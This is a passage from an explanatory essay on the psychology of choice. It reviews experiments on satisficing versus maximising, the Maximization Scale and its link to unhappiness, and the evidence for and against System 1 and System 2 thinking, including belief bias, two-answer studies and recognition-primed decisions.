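| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

These thresholds correctly classified about 86 per cent of the decisions to stop or go on when the sums were simple, and about 78 per cent when they were hard. Someone who stopped at random would have matched the thresholds half the time. The fit varied considerably between students, and a few followed no such rule.

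Caplin and colleagues also found evidence against two other explanations. The first was that students searched for a fixed time and then took the best option they had found. However, those who came across a large amount early stopped quickly, and those who switched most often took longest. The second was that students checked every option but made mistakes in their arithmetic. The mistakes would have had to be very large to explain their final choices, and students who made such mistakes would have switched to worse options more often than these students did. Even with mistakes that large, they should have missed the best of forty hard sums only 44 per cent of the time, but they missed it 81 per cent of the time.

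### Were the thresholds the best ones?

Students who stopped at a threshold may still have been maximising, if the threshold was their reservation value, the amount at which searching further is no longer worth the effort. They knew how the amounts were distributed, and they set lower thresholds for harder sums, as a maximiser would if harder sums took more effort.

But the best threshold does not depend on how many options are on the list, and theirs rose with the number. The size of the discrepancy is easiest to see in the ordinary version of the task, where the best threshold stays the same throughout a round. For amounts distributed like these, one more look is worth about $4e^{-R/4}$ dollars to someone who already holds *R* dollars, so the best threshold satisfies

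$$4e^{-R/4} = k$$

where *k* is the cost of working out one option. With simple sums, the estimated thresholds were 10.05 dollars for ten options and 16.38 for forty. If both were optimal, working out a sum must have cost a student 32 cents on the short list and 7 cents on the long one, although the sums were equally hard.

Some of this rise may come from the estimation method. Caplin and colleagues counted a student as having stopped early only if she missed the best option. On a list of ten, the best option is worth just under 12 dollars on average, so anyone who missed it usually ended up with less than that, whatever she was aiming for.

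The main experiment provides another test, because students have less to gain from searching as the two minutes pass and it becomes more likely that the computer has already recorded their choice. An optimal searcher would lower her threshold over time, but Caplin and colleagues found no good evidence that the students did. They suggest that people may use a rule of thumb that works well enough in many settings, as Simon thought, and may not adjust it carefully to each one. For example, the length of a list in everyday life can be a clue to how good the options are, so it makes sense for a shopper to expect more from a long list. She may do the same in a laboratory where the length gives her no new information.

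Recording provisional choices also made people choose worse. Averaged over the six kinds of list, students missed the best option 34 per cent of the time in the ordinary task, 40 per cent with a two-minute limit, and 44 per cent when the computer could record their choice at any moment. So people in the main experiment probably stopped somewhat sooner than they otherwise would have.

It also gives some idea of the order in which people search, which Simon's model leaves open. About half the students worked from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. In a further experiment with sums of mixed difficulty, students tended to try the simpler ones first.

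### Choosing a snack in three seconds

A fixed threshold described people's choices less well when they had to hurry. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 41 hungry students as they chose among 4, 9 or 16 snacks within three seconds (*Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, 2011). The students had already rated every snack from −5 to 5, and at the end of the session they could eat the one they had chosen in a randomly selected round.

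A satisficing student with a threshold of 3 would take the first snack she saw that she had rated 3 or higher. She would go back to an earlier snack only if she ran out of time without finding one. A maximiser who lost nothing by looking would look at as many snacks as she could and take the best.

The students were good at choosing the best of the snacks they had looked at. Their decisions to stop looking fitted a mixed rule rather than either account. Under this rule, the chance of stopping rises with the time elapsed and with the rating of the best snack so far. The students also looked at certain parts of the screen first and more often, and chose the snacks shown there more often.

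The mixed rule is close to what Simon described, although Reutskaja and colleagues treat it as a rival to satisficing. If a shopper's standard falls from 4 to 2 as the seconds pass, she becomes more likely to stop, and she may go back to a snack she passed over earlier. The results are evidence against fixed aspiration levels, but Simon never claimed they were fixed.

### The Maximization Scale

Psychologists have studied a different question: do some people habitually want the best while others settle for good enough, and which of them are happier? Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, devised a questionnaire called the Maximization Scale, on which people rate their agreement with 13 statements from 1 to 7. Someone with a high score is likely to agree that she:

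- never settles for second best,
- checks other radio stations even when she quite likes what is playing,
- expects to try out many relationships before finding the perfect fit,
- struggles to pick a video to rent or a gift for a friend,
- writes several drafts of even simple letters.

Schwartz and colleagues call high scorers maximisers and low scorers satisficers, though they accept that the difference is a matter of degree. Their category of satisficers is slightly broader than Simon's, because someone can score low either because she has a clear standard and stops when she meets it, or because she doesn't much mind what she gets.

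Barry Schwartz and his colleagues gave a questionnaire measuring the tendency to maximise to 1,747 people in seven samples: four groups of students, health workers at a seminar, travellers at a railway station and people waiting for jury service. Higher scores went with more regret (a correlation of 0.52), more symptoms of depression (0.34) and less happiness (−0.25). The correlation with happiness ranged from −0.10 in one group of students to −0.34 in another. A correlation of −0.25 means that differences in score correspond to only about 6 per cent of the variation in happiness, so many of the maximisers must have been happy and many of the satisficers unhappy.

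Schwartz and colleagues had expected such a link. A renter who wants the best flat in the city can't be sure she has it unless she has seen them all, and every new advertisement gives her another reason to doubt her choice. She may also compare her flat with her friends' flats, because "the best" is hard to recognise otherwise. If she wanted only a good enough flat, she could ignore new advertisements and her friends' flats.

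The role of regret is less certain. When Schwartz and colleagues accounted for people's tendency to regret, the link between maximising and happiness shrank from −0.25 to −0.08. However, people reported their regret and happiness at the same time, and unhappy people may well dwell more on the choices they didn't make.

A bargaining game tested more directly whether regret explains why maximisers are less satisfied. Players offered part of a sum of money to a simulated opponent, who could refuse. In some rounds they then learned the smallest offer the opponent would have accepted, which showed them whether they had given away too much. If regret were the explanation, maximisers should have been especially dissatisfied in those rounds. Maximisers were less satisfied in general, but learning the figure made no further difference. They may have guarded against regret in advance, since they offered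 less than half the money in 48 per cent of those rounds and in 36 per cent of the others.

### Better-paid jobs

*Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006) followed graduating students from 11 colleges and universities as they looked for work. In November, 548 students answered 11 statements from the maximisation scale and described their plans. Many of them answered further surveys in February and May, when they were accepting offers.

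The half with the higher maximising scores found jobs with an average salary of $44,515, which was 20 per cent more than the other half's $37,085. Yet they rated their job satisfaction at 7.02 out of 9, compared with 7.58. They were also more anxious, tired and pessimistic in all three surveys. Maximisers still had higher salaries and lower satisfaction after Iyengar and colleagues allowed for gender, age, subject, grades and university rank.

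The figures for salary and satisfaction come from only about 130 students, who had not yet started the jobs they were rating. Salary was also the only measure of how good a job was. Students with high scores relied more on company rankings, careers advisers and comparisons with their friends, which partly explained their higher pay. They did not get significantly more interviews or offers. If these influences led them to give more weight to pay and less to what they would enjoy, they might have been right to feel less satisfied.

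Dissatisfied students had more often fantasised about other jobs and wished they had pursued more options. Once Iyengar and colleagues controlled for both, students' maximising scores no longer predicted their satisfaction. They conclude that maximisers are less satisfied because they dwell on what they might have had. But the students reported their wish for more options in the same survey as their satisfaction, so disappointment may have led to the wish as well as resulted from it.

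### Wanting the best, searching and finding it hard to decide

The questionnaire itself may also produce part of the link with unhappiness. Someone can want the best without needing several drafts to write a letter, and a person who struggles to choose a video may simply be indecisive. Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008), in *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, kept three of the original statements and added six of their own, such as "I will wait for the best option, no matter how long it takes". They then gave both versions to 191 students and compared how the scores correlated with other measures:

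| | Original scale | Revised scale |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | −0.24 | 0.04 |
| Neuroticism | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Indecisiveness | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Regret | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Effort spent on past decisions | 0.08 | 0.21 |

With the revised scale, maximisers were as satisfied with their lives as anyone else, though still more prone to regret. The last row matters because a measure of maximising should predict how hard people search. The revised scale did this better, but only modestly, and the students were reporting their own past behaviour.

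By 2016 psychologists had published 11 versions of the maximisation scale. Cheek and Schwartz (2016), in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, reviewed them and found that they defined maximising differently. In studies of more than 5,000 people, Nenkov and colleagues divided the original scale into three parts, covering high standards, searching through alternatives, and difficulty making decisions. High standards had no link with happiness, depression or satisfaction with life. People who searched through many alternatives were less satisfied with their lives, and people who found decisions difficult were less satisfied and more depressed. Turner and colleagues later wrote new questions about searching and difficulty, and found that only difficulty was linked to lower happiness.

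The link between maximising and unhappiness is most consistent for people who find it hard to decide. For those who search a lot, it depends on the questionnaire, and for those who simply want the best, it largely disappears. Schwartz, who helped devise the original scale, came to agree that difficulty in deciding should not be part of the definition. He and Cheek treat this difficulty as a possible cause or result of maximising, which they define as wanting the best and searching through the alternatives to find it.

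They also distinguish wanting the best from having high standards, which several of the revised scales treat as the same. A renter who insists on a hundred square metres and a river view, and takes the first flat that has both, is a satisficer with a high aspiration level. A renter who looks at every cheap studio in the city to be sure of getting the best one is a maximiser, even though most of those studios would not meet the first renter's standards.

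### Would satisficing make people more contented?

Even a strong correlation would not show that satisficing makes people happier. Unhappiness might instead lead people to maximise, since someone who feels low may doubt her choices, keep looking for something better and compare herself with others. In earlier experiments by Lyubomirsky and Ross, learning that someone else had done better upset unhappy people more than happy ones. Anxiety could also cause both the searching and the unhappiness, in which case a person who forced herself to take the first acceptable flat might worry just as much about having stopped looking.

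In November, before most of the job-seekers had anything to regret, students with high maximising scores already rated their negative feelings about the search at 5.54 out of 9, against 4.81 for the rest. After Iyengar and colleagues controlled for this starting mood, and for how much the students dwelt on other options and relied on outside advice, maximising no longer predicted how bad they felt in February or May. Maximising might still have affected their feelings through those two habits. But the study was observational, so it can't show whether the students would have felt better if they had searched less.

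To find out whether maximising makes people less happy, researchers have to change how people choose. Cheek and Schwartz describe experiments from 2014 in which Ma and Roese put some participants into a "maximizing mind-set" by getting them to compare options and aim for the best. These participants felt more regret, were less satisfied and were more likely to return or exchange what they had chosen, which is evidence that maximising can make people less content. But Diab and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which Kmett, Arkes and Jones had some school-leavers use a decision aid that made them weigh up the features of different colleges carefully. These students were more satisfied with the college they chose than those without the aid.

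Both results can be right, since people can compare colleges carefully without insisting on the best one. It may also matter whether people can change their minds. In a 2015 study by Shiner, maximisers were less satisfied than satisficers after decisions they couldn't reverse, but more satisfied, at least in the short term, after decisions they could. All three studies measured how people felt about particular choices, and someone can be disappointed with a purchase without being less happy with her life.

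## How good is the evidence for System 1 and System 2?

Kahneman called System 1 and System 2 fictitious characters, but they represent the testable claim that people have two different kinds of thinking, one automatic and one deliberate, rather than a single kind done with more or less care. In most versions of the theory, a quick answer comes to mind first, and deliberation sometimes corrects it. Experiments provide fairly good evidence that deliberation needs mental resources that intuition can do without, but much weaker evidence that deliberation corrects an initial quick answer.

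### From a card puzzle to a bestseller

The theory grew out of research on reasoning errors. In a puzzle by the British psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people are asked which cards they would turn over to test the rule that any card with an A has a 3 on its back. The answer is A and 7, because only a card with an A and a number other than 3 can break the rule. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich report that about 10 per cent of people get this right. Most choose A alone, or A and 3. They defend their choice with arguments about logic, although they seem just to have picked cards named in the rule. In 1975 Wason and Evans suggested that people choose the cards by one kind of process and justify the choice by another.

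Psychologists who studied learning and social judgement independently developed similar theories. In 1996 Steven Sloman distinguished associative thinking from rule-based thinking. Stanovich introduced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999 while comparing about a dozen such theories, and by 2004 he could list 23. He and Richard West also found that, on many reasoning problems, people who did well on intelligence tests were more likely to give the textbook answer. Kahneman wrote about the idea with Shane Frederick in 2002, and his 2011 book brought it to the public.

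Evans (2008) noted that authors described the two systems in remarkably consistent terms. It was tempting to conclude that all the features go together, so that any fast thought must also be unconscious, associative and prone to error. Evans and Stanovich's narrower definition, based on working memory, leaves most of them as typical companions:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Runs automatically, without working memory | Needs working memory, and lets people think through imaginary situations |
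| Typical features | Fast, unconscious, associative, biased, unrelated to intelligence | Slow, conscious, rule-based, correct, related to intelligence |

Whether a quick answer is right depends partly on the surroundings. Someone who has shopped at the same market for years may be able to pick a good melon at a glance. But in a supermarket whose owners have arranged the shelves to make people spend more, her quick reactions may lead her to buy things she doesn't want.

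### The priming studies

Some of the research in Kahneman's book failed to replicate, so readers may doubt the distinction between System 1 and System 2 too. The failures were mainly in research on social priming, the idea that a slight cue can change people's behaviour without their noticing. In the best-known study, published in 1996, John Bargh and his colleagues had students unscramble sentences containing words associated with old age. These students then walked down the corridor more slowly than other students. Kahneman presented such results as examples of System 1 at work and told his readers that they had no choice but to believe them.

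In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and his colleagues repeated the walking experiment with infrared sensors and found no such effect. In another experiment, the students slowed down only when the experimenters expected them to. That year Kahneman warned researchers in the field that they faced a "train wreck", and in 2017 he admitted that he had put too much faith in studies with too few participants.

These failures are a good reason to doubt that trivial cues have large effects on behaviour. But the theory that people think in two ways does not depend on whether reading the word "wrinkle" makes them walk slowly. Evans and his colleagues had built their theory on reasoning errors long before the priming studies, and it has to be judged by a different set of experiments.

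### Belief against logic

If people have two kinds of thinking, researchers should be able to interfere with one and leave the other alone. Many have tried this with syllogisms, in which people judge whether a conclusion must follow from two premises. Here is one from a set of experiments that Evans, Barston and Pollard published in 1983: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow, because both premises could hold even if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world. Yet 71 per cent of participants accepted it. Evans and Stanovich give these rates of acceptance for the four kinds of argument:

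| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Someone who judged by logic alone would accept every valid argument and reject every invalid one. On average, participants were 32 percentage points more likely to accept an argument if it was valid, but 47 points more likely if they found the conclusion believable. Psychologists call the influence of believability "belief bias".

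Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer objected in 2011 that belief bias may show only a conflict between two rules, such as "accept what follows" and "accept what is true". Evans and Stanovich agree that the table shows two influences on people's answers, but not necessarily two kinds of thinking. They rely instead on experiments in which people had to answer quickly or keep something else in mind while they reasoned. Both pressures made people reason less logically and rely more on belief.

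The influence of belief grew under pressure, which simple confusion would not explain. If a third of the participants in the table had guessed, the influence of belief would have shrunk from 47 points to about 31, and the influence of logic from 32 to about 21. This suggests that logical reasoning needed the time and memory that the researchers took away, while the influence of belief did not. Pressure also makes people more likely to match the cards to the words in Wason's puzzle.

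Differences between people also fit the two-system account. People with higher cognitive ability resist belief bias better, but in a 2010 study they did so only when the instructions told them to reason logically. When Wason's puzzle has certain kinds of realistic content, people can solve it without much effort, and ability makes little difference.

Brain scans are also consistent with two systems, but they are weaker evidence. When people follow logic that conflicts with their beliefs, they show more activity in parts of the right prefrontal cortex that neuroscientists associate with self-control. However, a single process might also use more of the brain when the task is harder.

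The effect of pressure is often modest. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) cites one of the largest studies, in which Lawson, Larrick and Soll restricted people's thinking on a wide range of classic problems. Accuracy fell from 62 to 52 per cent, a drop of about a sixth. The effects can be smaller outside logical reasoning. Some psychologists predicted that people would be more generous when they had no time to deliberate, and a 2019 analysis of many experiments found an average increase of only 3.1 per cent.

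### Which answer comes first?

If people still give so many correct answers when they can hardly deliberate, it becomes less clear what deliberation does. In *Dual Process Theories of Thinking and Reasoning*, Evans divides the theories into two groups. In default-interventionist theories, which he, Stanovich and Kahneman prefer, automatic thinking supplies a default answer that the person may or may not then examine. In parallel theories such as Sloman's, both kinds of thinking start at once, and their answers compete if they differ.

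The usual illustration is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people think of 10 cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, then

$$x + (x + 1) = 1.10$$

and *x* is 5 cents. On the default account, a person thinks of 10 cents, and gets the problem right only if she stops to check. On the parallel account, she starts working out the sum as 10 cents comes to mind.

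The problem is one of three in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005 and which researchers now also give to language models. Each question has a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a patch of lily pads doubles every day and covers a lake after 48 days, it covers half the lake after 47 days, but many people say 24. Of the 3,428 people whom Frederick tested, most of them students, 17 per cent got all three right and 33 per cent got none.

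Frederick thought that people who solved the problems had often considered the wrong answer first. He based this on their remarks and what they had scribbled in the margin, but he didn't report how many had done so. Other researchers found that correct answers take longer, but that doesn't show that people think of the wrong answer first either. Someone who sets up the equation straight away will also be slow, even if she never thinks of 10 cents.

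Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) pointed out that, if the default account is right, people who answer 5 cents should know about both answers, because they had to reject 10 cents first. People who answer 10 cents should know only that answer, and so have no idea that it is wrong.

Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, tested which answer comes first by asking people to answer each problem twice, once immediately with the first thing that came to mind and again after as much thought as they liked. They ran four online experiments with about a hundred people in each. Half the problems were syllogisms. The others were like this one: a study includes 995 accountants and 5 clowns, and one of them, chosen at random, is funny. Is this person more likely to be an accountant or a clown? The description suggests a clown, but there are 199 times as many accountants, so the answer is an accountant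 unless being funny is at least 199 times as common among clowns as among accountants.

Bago and De Neys made it hard to deliberate over the first answer. In one experiment, people had three seconds. Bago and De Neys chose this limit because another group had needed nearly that long just to read the question and click on an answer at random. In another experiment, people had to remember a pattern of four dots on a grid while they gave their first answer. A third combined the deadline with the dots, and a fourth used only the instruction to be quick. The averages for the problems in which intuition and logic conflict were:

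| First answer | Final answer | Clowns and accountants | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right | Right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

When people ended up with the right answer, they had given it at once in 75 per cent of cases for problems like the one about clowns, and in 88 per cent for syllogisms. If very fast deliberation had produced these immediate right answers, the deadline and the dots should have made them rarer, but they didn't.

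Thinking again helped less than the default account would suggest. People corrected about 15 per cent of their wrong first answers to the problems about clowns and the like, and about 11 per cent to the syllogisms. They also abandoned some right answers, so the net gain in accuracy was about 7 percentage points on one kind of problem and 2 on the other. When people changed their minds, they had been less confident at first and took longer over the second answer, much as Evans and Stanovich would expect.

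Some of the correct first answers must have been lucky guesses, because every question had only two options. Control problems, in which intuition and logic agree, give a rough idea of how many. If everyone who first got a control problem wrong was guessing, and people guessed equally often on the harder problems, luck could explain about 8 of the 33 percentage points of correct first answers on the problems about clowns and accountants, and about 23 of the 46 on the syllogisms. The clown and accountant problems are therefore better evidence for fast logic than the syllogisms, although the syllogisms have the higher figure in the table.

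A person can also answer the clown problem correctly without weighing any probabilities. The numbers appeared on the screen last, along with the question, and 995 is hard to miss. Someone who chose the accountant because of that large number got the right answer by intuition, but that intuition need not have been logical.

Bago and De Neys then questioned the corrective account in *The Smart System 1* (2019), with seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem, a standard example used to support it. In *Reasoning and cognitive control, fast and slow*, Voudouri, Bago and colleagues (2023) studied self-control by asking people for a hurried first answer and then a final one. One of their tests was the Stroop task, in which a person sees a word such as "red" printed in blue and has to name the colour of the ink. People whose final answer was right had often been right in their first answer too, although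 many psychologists regard the task as a clear case of deliberate control over an automatic habit.

People who get a problem wrong also seem more aware of the conflict than Mata and colleagues' argument implies. De Neys reports that they usually take longer and feel less confident than on a control problem, even when they have little chance to deliberate. A few studies have found no such doubt.

Defenders of the default account can reply that three seconds is long enough for a little deliberation. De Neys concedes that nobody can rule this out, because the theory sets no limit on how long an intuitive thought can take. But he says the results stayed much the same when he and his colleagues shortened the deadlines and made the memory tasks harder. The problems are also small and rest on familiar principles, and nobody suggests that most people could multiply 17 by 24 by intuition.

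### What makes people stop and think?

The default account has another difficulty, which De Neys considers more basic than the experimental results. Suppose a person starts to deliberate because her intuitive answer, 10 cents, conflicts with the answer that deliberation would give. She can't notice the conflict until she has the second answer, which she can get only by deliberating. A light check on her intuitions doesn't remove the difficulty. If the check is enough to find the conflict, she doesn't need hard thinking to solve the problem, and if it isn't, she won't know that she should think harder.

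A parallel theory avoids this problem, since the decision-maker deliberates about everything, but this wastes effort when the quick answer is right. She must also either wait for the slow answer every time and lose the benefit of being quick, or act before it arrives and miss any conflict between the two answers.

De Neys proposes that the conflict is between two intuitions. Both 10 cents and 5 cents may come to mind, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and the person's uncertainty depends on how close those strengths are:

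$$U = 1 - |I_1 - I_2|$$

She deliberates when *U* rises above some threshold and stops when it falls below it again. De Neys gives no figure for the threshold, but suppose that it is 0.6. Three people might then respond to the problem as follows:

| Strength of "10 cents" | Strength of "5 cents" | Uncertainty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Says 10 cents, with a slight doubt |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Stops to think |
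| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Says 5 cents at once |

The person in the middle row may give either answer. If she checks the sum and rejects 10 cents, the strength of that answer might drop to 0.2. Her uncertainty would then be 0.5, and she would stop thinking and say 5 cents. But she might instead look for a reason to believe her first hunch, as people do with Wason's cards.

The answer 10 cents could easily come to mind automatically, since $1.10 divides naturally into a dollar and ten cents. De Neys uses practice to explain how 5 cents could also come to mind automatically, even though finding it seems to take algebra. Most adults learned at school how to handle fractions, probabilities and simple equations, and what they once had to work out may now come to them without effort. On this view, many of the right answers still depend on System 2 reasoning that people did years earlier.

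So far, the model has explained the two-answer experiments and the doubts of people who get the problems wrong only after the fact. If researchers infer the strength of a person's intuitions from that person's answer, they can make the formula fit any answer, just as they can make any behaviour look optimal if they are free to choose how heavily to penalise thinking. To test the model, they would have to measure the strengths separately, for instance from how confident people are when they see each answer alone.

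The formula also does not include the stakes. Under the formula, Balfour would have been maximally uncertain if his intuitions about his two staircases were equally strong, and he would have kept deliberating even though he had nothing to gain by it.

### Two kinds of thinking or one?

De Neys says his argument applies equally well if intuition and deliberation differ only in degree. Other critics think the difference is only one of degree, or that dividing thinking into two types was a mistake from the start.

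In 2009 Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued that the features usually listed for each system don't reliably occur together. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer pointed out that six pairs of opposites, such as fast or slow and conscious or unconscious, can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but that only two of those combinations would occur if thinking came in two kinds defined by all six pairs. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that researchers had assumed the features go together without showing it. An experienced driver, for example, sets off on purpose and can stop when she likes, which sounds like System 2, but she changes gear with hardly any attention, which sounds like System 1.

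Evans and Stanovich reply that no particular theorist claimed a perfect match. They argue that one feature is enough to separate the two kinds, and they have chosen dependence on working memory. This answers the objection, but the theory now supports fewer conclusions. Someone who learns that a friend chose her flat in ten seconds can no longer conclude that she used System 1, or that she probably chose badly.

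Working memory may not provide a sharp boundary either, since people can use a little of it or a lot. Evans and Stanovich place some differences of degree inside System 2. A person may deliberate carefully or casually, depending partly on her personality and culture, but she is deliberating either way. That seems reasonable for two people who both work through a syllogism. It is less clear whether someone is deliberating when she glances at the bat-and-ball problem and half notices that 10 cents can't be right.

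Kruglanski and Gigerenzer propose that people always think by applying rules. An expert who sees the answer at once may even be using the same rule as a beginner who works it out. Evans and Stanovich consider this irrelevant, because an abacus and a pocket calculator both follow the rules of arithmetic but work by different mechanisms. They also point out that people can usually explain how they reached a correct answer, whereas nobody ever says they accepted a syllogism because they liked the conclusion.

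*Only One?* (2013), a commentary published alongside Evans and Stanovich's article, replied that the default-interventionist model looks much like the single-process theory it opposes. This objection has some merit. If people can apply either easy or demanding rules, and fall back on the easy ones when they are short of time, they will show more belief bias under time pressure, as Evans and Stanovich also predict. Gradually increasing people's memory load might not settle the matter, because both sides could expect logical reasoning to get gradually worse.

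Supporters and critics of the distinction between System 1 and System 2 can agree that some answers come to mind without effort while others require working memory, and that either sort can be wrong. They disagree about whether this difference amounts to two kinds of thinking. Psychologists who believe it does disagree among themselves about how often deliberation corrects a first answer and what prompts people to deliberate.

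Researchers in other fields often take the two systems for granted. The economists Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, assume that a person deliberates with probability *α* and then picks the best option. Otherwise she chooses by intuition, and her chance of picking each option is in proportion to its immediate appeal, *w*. The probability that she chooses *x* from a set *S* is therefore

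$$\rho(x,S) = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} w(y)} + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[x \text{ is the best in } S]$$

Suppose flat A is better but flat B has three times the immediate appeal, and the renter deliberates 40 per cent of the time. She will choose A with probability 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.55. Masatlioglu and Vu designed their formula to cover both architectures, so *α* gives only the chance that deliberation settles the choice, not how it does so. When they applied the formula to data on choices between earlier and later rewards, it fitted better than several standard models.

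A good fit helps an economist predict what people will choose, but it is not evidence that they think in two ways. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that the same formula also describes a person who sometimes remembers which option is best and otherwise picks at random, with each option's chance proportional to its appeal. It also describes someone who follows an expert's ranking on some days and ignores it on others. An observer who sees only the renter's choices could not tell these people apart.

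## Is System 1 the satisficer and System 2 the maximiser?

It is tempting to think that System 1 satisfices and System 2 maximises. Taking the first acceptable option saves effort, and so does trusting the first answer that comes to mind. Comparing every option is hard work, and so is deliberate reasoning. But a person can save effort in one way without saving it in the other, and all four combinations occur:

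| | Satisficing | Maximising |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | A fire commander carries out the first workable plan he recognises | A person reaches quickly for a target, with nearly the best possible aim |
| **Slow** | A chess player calculates until she finds a good enough move | A renter works out the expected utility of every flat |

### Fire commanders and fast fingers

In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a study from the mid-1980s, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions they had made in unusual emergencies. They found signs that the commander had compared two or more options in fewer than 12 per cent of the decisions. In over 80 per cent, the commander had recognised the situation as a familiar type and known from experience what to do.

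On this account, which Klein (2008) calls the recognition-primed decision model, experience gives experts a stock of patterns, each linked to a typical response. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the response. If he foresees a problem, he alters the response or thinks of another. In one rescue that Klein described, a commander had to lift an injured woman from the supports of a road sign. He considered two kinds of harness in turn and rejected both, because fastening either would have meant moving her dangerously. He then thought of a ladder belt, decided it would work and stopped looking.

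This is Simon's procedure, with "it will work" as the aspiration level. But the evidence comes from interviews after the event, and a commander may have compared options too quickly to notice or remember. Some of his thinking is also slow. In 2009 Kahneman and Klein agreed that the plan comes to mind automatically but that imagining how it will go is deliberate. The commander is a purely fast satisficer only when he skips that step and acts as soon as a plan seems workable.

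Fast movements can come close to maximising. In experiments published in 2003, Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy asked people to touch a small green circle on a screen within about 0.7 seconds. Touching the green circle won points, but touching a red circle beside it, often overlapping it, could lose them several times as many. Nobody's finger lands in exactly the same place every time, so the best place to aim depends on the penalty and on how much the person's touches scatter.

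Suppose a player wins 1 point if she touches a strip 18 millimetres wide, loses 5 if she lands to the left of it and gets nothing if she lands to the right. If her touches are normally distributed around her aim with standard deviation $\sigma$, her expected score is greatest when she aims to the right of the strip's centre by

$$\frac{\sigma^2 \ln 6}{18} \text{ millimetres}$$

If her touches scatter with a standard deviation of 6 millimetres, she should aim 3.6 millimetres to the right, for an average of 0.71 points a touch. Aiming at the centre would average 0.53. A player with half as much scatter should move her aim by only 0.9 millimetres.

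Trommershäuser and her colleagues found that people adjusted their aim in about the right way, and most scored nearly as much as their scatter allowed. The players had practised first, and people did less well in a later experiment with less symmetrical targets. A good score also doesn't show that anyone compared every possible aim. The players maximised in the sense that they chose nearly the best option, which is all that expected utility theory describes.

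There is also good evidence for slow satisficing. Simon's chess player has to hold positions in mind while she works through the replies to a move, but she stops when she finds a move that is good enough. The New York students who chose among sums written out in words had to work out each amount, but they too stopped at a threshold, which differed from the one an optimal searcher would have used.

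### Deliberation that settles for good enough

Evans made satisficing a principle of deliberate thought. In his theory of hypothetical thinking, a person considers one possibility at a time, beginning with whichever seems most relevant. She then examines it and keeps it unless she finds a reason to give it up. Evans called this last step the satisficing principle.

The syllogism about cigarettes shows how this could lead to a mistake. Someone might picture a world with cheap cigarettes and various expensive addictive drugs. Both premises hold in that world, and so does the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Because she already believes the conclusion, she stops deliberating there and accepts it without looking for a counterexample.

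If Evans is right, people should accept an invalid conclusion more often when the first possibility they think of supports it. In 1999, Evans and his colleagues found that people accepted some invalid conclusions about as often as valid ones and others hardly at all, although all the invalid ones were possible given the premises. We would expect this if most people judged each conclusion by a single possibility and seldom looked for a counterexample.

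A renter knows that her aspiration level is 60 square metres, but someone solving a syllogism may not realise that she has accepted an answer without fully checking it. Evans's principle therefore describes when deliberation stops, but it doesn't imply that the person has chosen a standard or thinks an adequate answer will do.

### Intuition as recognition

Simon treated intuition as separate from satisficing and explained it as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Something in the situation reminds an expert of what she has learned, and her memory supplies the answer.

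Simon's main evidence came from chess. In 1973 William Chase and Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each. The master then replaced about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master lost nearly all of this advantage. Only three people took part, but later studies also found that masters remember real positions far better than random ones. Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, and he described intuitive judgements as "analyses frozen into habit".

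Recognition can suggest a move to a chess player, but it doesn't determine when she should stop looking. A master with ten seconds left on her clock may play the first good move she sees, while with an hour left she can follow the old chess advice to look for a better one. She recognises the same move in both cases but uses a different stopping rule.

Kahneman and Gigerenzer both studied quick rules of thumb, or heuristics, but drew opposite lessons from them. Kahneman and Amos Tversky looked for the errors that heuristics cause. In 1983 they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman later attributed such answers to System 1, which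 replaces a hard question about probability with an easier one about resemblance.

Gigerenzer objected that the problem was misleading, and pointed to studies in which far fewer people made the mistake when asked how many of a hundred women like Linda would fit each description. He was more interested in where heuristics succeed. In 2002 Daniel Goldstein and Gigerenzer reported that 62 per cent of a group of Chicago students correctly said that San Diego had more people than San Antonio. In a group of Munich students, all of them did. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio and simply chose the city they recognised. (San Antonio has since overtaken San Diego, so the same shortcut would now mislead them.)

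Gigerenzer would disagree with anyone who concluded from Kahneman alone that System 1 settles for a rough answer and System 2 finds the best one. He thinks that simple rules often do better than complex calculation, and he doesn't accept the two systems. Neither the students judging Linda nor those comparing cities were satisficing in Simon's sense, because they had two options in front of them and didn't need to search for more or set an aspiration level.

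### Habit and planning

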